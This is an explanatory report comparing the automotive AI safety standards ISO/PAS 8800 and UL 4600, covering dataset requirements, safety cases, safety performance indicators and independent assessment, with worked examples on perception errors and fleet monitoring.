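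In the example, the chosen network meets the required score until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't relate this number to the four levels of fog in the requirement, so a reader can't tell whether the network passes in thick fog. If it doesn't, the engineers can add data, change the design, or ask the vehicle's designers to keep the car from driving itself in fog that thick. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report any part of the input space where the network falls short.

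Each stage adds a piece to the assurance argument, which ends with the verification results. Hawkins leaves out monitoring on the road. According to the Qualcomm engineers, the specification requires a company to monitor its AI system after release, prepare a response to unacceptable risks, and approve any modified version again before using it. A carmaker could monitor a stop-sign detector by comparing its reports with a map and counting the signs it missed.

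### Extension or departure

Salako and Muhammad write that ISO/PAS 8800 "tailors and extends" the two older standards. That description is accurate for most of the new standard's elements, but less accurate for its treatment of data.

| Element | Earlier automotive practice | ISO/PAS 8800 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level hazards | Engineers analyse the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Engineers start from the results of that analysis | Kept |
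| Allocation of requirements | Each component receives its share of the safety requirements | The AI system and its parts do too | Kept |
| Hardware faults and ordinary bugs | ISO 26262 applies | ISO 26262 still applies | Kept |
| Test design | Engineers test boundary values, equivalence classes and likely errors | They use the same methods on weather, light and other conditions | Adapted |
| Choice of development measures | Tables grade methods by integrity level | Developers argue that their measures are sufficient | Adapted |
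| Monitoring in use | ISO 21448 includes activities during operation | Developers also approve each changed model again | Adapted |
| Data | Software requirements barely touch on it | Datasets have their own requirements, safety analysis and lifecycle | New |

The test methods in the fourth row are the black-box methods that Salay and colleagues had found to work unchanged. Hawkins's pictures from the extremes of each range are the equivalent of boundary values for an image detector. A defender of the strong form can fairly cite the first four rows as support.

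ISO/PAS 8800 is the first automotive standard to treat gaps in a dataset as safety defects that somebody is responsible for finding. Engineers trace a requirement for ordinary software to a line of code, but under this standard they trace it to a requirement on a dataset, look for gaps in the images that could make the network violate it, and keep the evidence. The missing pictures of yellow vests in the warehouse example would be such a defect.

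ISO/PAS 8800 also applies statistical targets and an acceptable level of remaining risk to individual components. Both are new compared with the software part of ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 had already introduced them for whole driving functions. Engineers who follow the software part of ISO 26262 argue from the quality of their process and remove the faults they find, without stating how often a program may be wrong. A score of 0.90 over a test set is a different kind of evidence, since it shows that errors remain. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the component's developers argue that the remaining errors are tolerable and report the known ones to the vehicle's designers.

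Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a finished system-level analysis of the vehicle and requires the AI requirements to be traceable to it, but gives no method for deriving those requirements from the analysis. The same gap appears in York's lane-keeping study and in Hawkins's unexplained 95 per cent figure.

Nolte and colleagues try to connect hazards to requirements for training data by describing how the car should behave before anyone decides how to build it. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out between parked cars. A hazard analysis shows that the car might pass too fast to stop, and a SOTIF analysis shows that nobody specified how it should handle hidden areas where a person might be standing. If engineers use machine learning, the training images must therefore contain labelled hidden areas. The reasoning is convincing, but it establishes only what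 kind of images to collect, not how many are needed or how well the network must perform.

They also use the example to argue that engineers blame AI for too much. A specification for hand-written software would also have omitted the hidden pedestrian, because nobody can describe an open world completely. This supports the weak form of the argument. But they still count neural networks' opacity and sensitivity to small input changes as problems specific to AI, so their position does little to support the strong form.

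Because ISO/PAS 8800 asks companies to argue that their work is sufficient instead of giving them graded tables of methods, two companies can justify very different amounts of work. Padma Iyenghar, a safety consultant writing in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025), wants to add phases for data, training and deployment to ISO 26262, each with recommended test methods. Her scheme draws on a 2023 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 and so far covers only integrity levels A and B, while failing to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic could easily rate D, the strictest level.

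### Components rated as not safety-relevant

The Qualcomm engineers object that some components never go through this process. Some teams assume that a part rated QM under ISO 26262 can't be dangerous, so they don't examine it under ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800 either.

Their example is hands-off driving, which lets the driver release the wheel on certain motorways while still supervising the car. A perception component checks that the car is on such a road. Suppose it mistakes an ordinary road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly calculated path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The engineers rate this S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives a result of QM. They note that the driver is responsible for checking the road before switching the function on.

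Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further assessment because its severity and controllability are both above zero. At this step, the requirement applies even if the situation is rare and there is no fault. The QM rating also relies on the driver, and the crash in Tempe showed that an inattentive driver provides little protection.

The criticism is sound, though it applies more to how companies use the standards than to what the standards require. ISO 21448 has never been limited to components with an integrity level. Companies add that restriction when they first sort their components by ISO 26262 rating and discard the QM ones.

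The paper's solution is less convincing than its account of the problem. The paper derives nine requirements for the component. One is that it classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that it produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If it classifies the road at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.

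Even the stricter half is hard to relate to the risk. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The paper suggests a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, which would be met only if no more than one error in 1,000 led to such an event. The authors reasonably propose tightening the requirements until test results meet the target, but they present the numbers as a proof of concept and report no tests.

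### Status and neighbouring documents

ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard, and ISO can publish it sooner. It lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once for up to three more. ISO's working group on safety and AI in road vehicles therefore has until the end of 2027 to get ISO/PAS 8800 extended, converted into another kind of document or withdrawn.

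Two related documents differ from ISO/PAS 8800 mainly in scope. ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of a whole automated driving system, including its design, verification and validation, so it can supply the vehicle-level requirements that an AI developer starts from. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which continues the work of a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers functional safety and AI in every industry, while ISO/PAS 8800 provides the detail specific to cars.

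*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how neural network weaknesses are treated in nine standards and regulations, including UL 4600, the safety case standard for autonomous products. It describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that none of the nine documents covers neural network weaknesses completely.

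Language models expose gaps in the specification. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of a language model in a vehicle, with delayed steering as its example of a hazard. It finds that the specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what people want from it, and that the solutions they offer are incomplete. The carmaker also depends on the model's supplier for much of the evidence. Hawkins's engineers could remove German signs from their dataset and retrain, but a company that buys a finished language model usually can't inspect or correct the training data.

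## UL 4600, the safety case standard for autonomous products

A car's AI components can satisfy ISO/PAS 8800 even if the fleet is unsafe, for example because the remote staff can't keep up with the cars' requests. UL 4600 requires the developer of a self-driving car, or of another machine that moves without human supervision, to present a safety case for the whole product and everything its safety depends on.

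Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US non-profit that writes safety standards, began developing UL 4600 with the company Edge Case Research. The main technical contributor was Philip Koopman, who worked with Edge Case Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that an international panel of 31 experts voted to approve the standard. UL (2020) announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors, object tracking and assessment, among others. The third and most recent edition, from March 2023, added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

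### A checklist for an argument

The core of UL 4600 is 13 chapters of numbered clauses. Each clause states something the safety case must establish. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each clause has a list of "prompt elements", details the developer should address. UL grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marks some as pitfalls, or mistakes to avoid. In its scope statement for the third edition, UL (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects developers to add anything else that matters for their product.

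Process standards such as ISO 26262 specify which methods engineers should use at each level of risk, while UL 4600 lets developers choose their methods. They can look for hazards with STPA, HAZOP or fault trees, and can follow ISO 26262 for the brakes, because UL 4600 permits but doesn't require the use of other standards. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told Mobility Engineering that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it. He thought its purpose was to make a company assemble its safety argument in a structured way.

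UL 4600 also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares UL 4600's definitions with those in the ISO standards. Under UL 4600, a product is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so the developer decides what counts as safe and then argues that the product meets that definition.

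Two other definitions are stricter than their ISO 26262 counterparts. A loss in UL 4600 includes damage to property or the environment as well as injury to people. Acceptable risk applies to the whole product, whereas carmakers using ISO 26262 usually judge each hazard separately. Suppose a car has 200 hazards, each expected to kill someone once in a billion hours. Each might look tolerable alone, but together they would kill someone once in five million hours. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks.

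### Conditions the car is not designed for

A developer can leave difficult conditions out of the operational design domain, but must then argue that doing so doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL's scope statement gives the example of a car that isn't designed for snow. Snow still belongs in the safety case, because unforecast snow can start falling during a trip. The developer might argue that the car can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the city where the car operates that occasional stops are acceptable.

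The example is useful but incomplete, because snow falls on every car in a city at the same time. A developer who multiplies the risk of one stopped car by the frequency of snow will underestimate the effect of several hundred stopping together. Waymo's cars caused this kind of trouble when traffic signals failed in San Francisco.

Someone working through UL 4600 would have had a fair chance of considering that event. The situations that UL describes as within scope include a fire scene with crowds, hoses on the road and traffic signals without power. In 2024, Koopman and Widen listed several occasions when large numbers of robotaxis had become stranded, including one attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power to traffic signals.

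UL 4600 only partly covers the people who help the cars. A safety case has to identify what it relies on them to do, but the standard doesn't specify how to make sure they do it acceptably. It also excludes the supervision of prototypes by a human driver, which was Uber's main protection in Tempe.

### What the developer must show about learned components

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined UL 4600's sections on sensing, perception and machine learning, in the draft that the panel voted on. One clause requires the developer to show that perception works acceptably. The evidence must include the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports where there are none). The developer can add other measures and decides how to test. This requirement would apply equally to a hand-written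 detector. The two rates, like York's accuracy figure for lane markings, don't show how long errors last.

UL 4600's clearest special demand on learned components concerns training data, which ordinary software doesn't have. The safety case has to address the effects of data that may be wrong, incomplete or biased, and UL lists machine learning training data alongside test data and field reports. The standard therefore requires evidence about gaps such as the pictures of yellow vests missing from the training data of Negri's warehouse network, and the same heading covers a badly kept accident log.

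UL 4600 covers robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when its input is poor or unusual, mostly through general requirements. The developer must consider sensors that deliver inaccurate, incomplete or misleading data, whatever kind of software receives it. Engineers have more to investigate when that software is a neural network, because small changes in an image can alter the network's output unpredictably.

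Retraining counts as a software update. Ratiu and colleagues cite a clause requiring developers to mitigate the risks of updates and a provision tying in-service data to the product version that produced it. Developers therefore can't simply count a million kilometres driven with the old network as evidence for the new one. The same rule applies to a corrected line of code, but retraining usually requires far more retesting.

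Most of these demands apply to any autonomous product. Learned components need special work to meet them because a question such as whether the data are good enough has a different answer, and one that is harder to find, when the component learned its behaviour from those data.

### Safety performance indicators

The most distinctive part of UL 4600 is the safety performance indicator (SPI), which links a claim in the safety case to measurements. An SPI consists of a metric and a threshold, and Koopman's blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a number without a threshold isn't an SPI. If a camera misses 1 per cent of objects, whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect and what the safety case assumes. A measure of comfort, such as how smoothly the vehicle corners, isn't an SPI either if no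 safety claim depends on it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. The main claim is that the car will not hit them, and the lesser claim that it will stay one metre away supports this. Pedestrians sometimes step towards a car, so some breaches are unavoidable and the engineers need a threshold.

Suppose the safety case allows one breach per 10,000 km. A fleet of 200 cars that each drive 300 km a day covers 420,000 km in a week, so it is allowed 42 breaches. One week the cars record 70. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold and the breaches were independent, 70 or more would occur in only about one week in 20,000, so chance is a poor explanation. Nobody has been hurt, but the claim about the buffer is false, and the argument that relies on it is weaker.

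The engineers then have to find out why. The patterns below are invented.

| Pattern in the 70 breaches | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One car accounts for 25 | A dirty or misaligned sensor | Withdraw and repair that car |
| The increase began with a software update | The new version drives closer or detects people later | Restore the old version |
| Most happened at one tram stop | The safety case assumed fewer people near the road | Keep the fleet away from the stop |
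| They are spread over all cars and streets | The design, or the threshold itself, is wrong | Slow the fleet, then revise the design or the argument |

Raising the threshold to 80 would also end the violation, and sometimes that is the right change, for instance if most breaches come from people walking up to a stationary car. But the developer would have to justify the new number in the safety case, where an assessor can see it.

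The buffer is a leading indicator, which warns of trouble before anyone is hurt. A count of collisions is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, and they are especially weak for rare events. Suppose the safety case allows one serious crash per 100 million km, and a fleet has one in its first 10 million km. Even at the allowed rate, the chance of at least one crash over that distance is almost 10 per cent, so the crash is only weak evidence that the true rate is higher. Two crashes would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200, but getting that evidence requires a second serious crash.

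Unlike a guard, an SPI need not change what a car does at the time. The guard brakes for a pedestrian in front of the car, while engineers learn from the SPI weeks later that cars are passing pedestrians too closely. Some violations are visible only in the records of a whole fleet.

### A safety case revised in service

Koopman and Widen write that carmakers following ISO 26262 generally presume a vehicle is safe once they release it for series production, and treat a defect found later as a mistake in development or manufacturing. A developer using SPIs expects to find mistakes in the safety case and has a procedure for correcting them. According to Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, a developer can respond to an SPI violation by restricting or grounding the fleet, changing the software or its training data, and revising the safety case and the SPIs.

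*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports a proposal from a research seminar to make this revision numerical. The safety case would supply the prior confidence that a claim is true, as in conservative Bayesian inference, and monitoring would raise or lower it. The participants noted that this is hard when the measurements depend on one another. For example, a dirty camera might trigger five indicators at once without providing five separate pieces of evidence.

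Choosing the right metric is also difficult. For Waymo's remote assistance, the share of assistants who are busy would have been a better choice than the more obvious metric, how long cars wait for an answer. In the simplified queue used above for the San Francisco power cut, the wait doesn't grow until every assistant is busy, so that metric would have looked perfect in every smaller outage. The share of busy assistants rises with the number of cars long before then.

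A more serious limitation for learned perception is that the car measures its distance from pedestrians with its own sensors and networks, so a pedestrian the network never detects produces no recorded breach, however close the car comes. If the network became worse at detecting people, the number of recorded breaches could even fall. Ratiu and colleagues make the general point that a claim can be false while its indicator is still satisfied.

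Developers can partly deal with this by comparing sensors. If the lidar recorded an object that the camera's network did not detect, engineers can check the recording and count the miss. They can also have people label a random sample of recordings. Neither method finds cases where every sensor missed a pedestrian who walked away unharmed.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators are working. One detects losses that occurred without violating any lower-level indicator. Another detects when new violations of an indicator arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones, a sign that the safety team is overloaded. The idea is sensible, but the first works only after a loss, and the proposal had not yet been tried on a real fleet.

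### Who checks the safety case

Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, describes two kinds of check. In a self-assessment, experts from the development team examine whether the argument is technically sound. An assessor, who must be independent but may work for the same company, then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and each claim can be traced to its evidence. The resulting report states how far the developer has met the requirements without revealing the safety case, and the developer doesn't have to publish any technical information.

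This arrangement relies heavily on the developer's own experts. An auditor can confirm that the safety case contains a claim about pedestrian detection, a test report and a threshold, but may not notice that none of the test images show a person pushing a bicycle. The audit of an STPA project against SAE J3307 had a similar limitation. An assessor employed by the company may also find it hard to delay a launch.

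One reply is that outsiders would struggle with the technical assessment because they know less about the product than its engineers. Another is that companies would resist a standard that forced them to disclose trade secrets. SPIs answer part of the criticism better, because they test the claims against events on the road, and a violation doesn't depend on the assessor's opinion. But the company chooses the indicators and holds the data, so the public still has to trust the company.

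Critics can make a similar complaint about the lack of a required safety level. One developer could define acceptable risk as matching an average human driver, another could aim to be 100 times safer, and both could conform to UL 4600. UL considers how much risk society should accept a question of law, policy and ethics, which a technical standard shouldn't settle. That division of work is reasonable if a regulator or legislature does settle the question. Until one does, a passenger can infer from a car's conformance to UL 4600 that the developer has made a structured argument, but can infer very little about how likely a crash is.

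Koopman himself thinks the existing definitions of safety, including those in UL 4600, need to change. He and Widen argue that these definitions only partly address problems such as cars that obstruct emergency services or break traffic laws. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman also notes that a safety case usually covers a stated use in a stated environment, which leaves open who ensures safety when the vehicle leaves that environment. The rule about justifying exclusions partly answers this question.

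### Use so far

UL 4600 is voluntary. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo called it a suggested standard and noted that it prescribes no overall design process or safety method. Waymo and the driverless truck developer Aurora have since published accounts of how they build their safety cases. These accounts show how the companies reason, but they aren't assessments against UL 4600. Ratiu and colleagues mention the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, a published template that builds on UL 4600 and makes SPIs central.

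According to Koopman's list of questions, the committee that approved the first edition included the US Department of Transportation and state government representatives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists UL 4600 in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD's *ANSI/UL 4600*), which makes the standard easier to find but gives it no legal force.

### Compared with ISO/PAS 8800

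| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles | A whole autonomous product and the services it depends on |
| Form | A lifecycle of activities, with an assurance argument for the AI system | Clauses and prompts for a safety case, with no prescribed method |
| Learned components | The main subject, with a separate lifecycle for datasets | One subject among many, covered by specific and general clauses |
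| Evidence | Requirements traced to data, results on separate test data, known shortfalls | Support for every claim, error rates for perception, SPIs, independent assessment |

A developer can follow ISO/PAS 8800 for a pedestrian detector and use the resulting argument as one branch of a UL 4600 safety case. That argument has to support a claim about the vehicle, such as that it avoids pedestrians, and the developer can use SPIs to check whether the claim still holds after release. The developer still has to work out how the detector's error rate affects the risk of a crash, because neither document supplies that calculation.

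UL 4600 supports the weak form of the argument about learned components. It treats safety as a property of the whole product, including its maintenance, infrastructure and support staff, and applies one framework to learned and ordinary parts. Troubitsyna and colleagues similarly write that using machine learning in a component should not, in some respects, radically change system safety engineering.

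The safety arguments for a network and a brake controller differ in content, although a defender of the strong form could point out that both consist of claims and evidence. For the brake controller, engineers can draw on established knowledge of how hardware and code fail. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that no comparable theory exists for learned models, so engineers lack a clear basis for deciding what to test. UL similarly told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in a submission that AI will probably need new approaches to validating machine learning. Engineers have to develop those approaches separately before a safety case can include their results.
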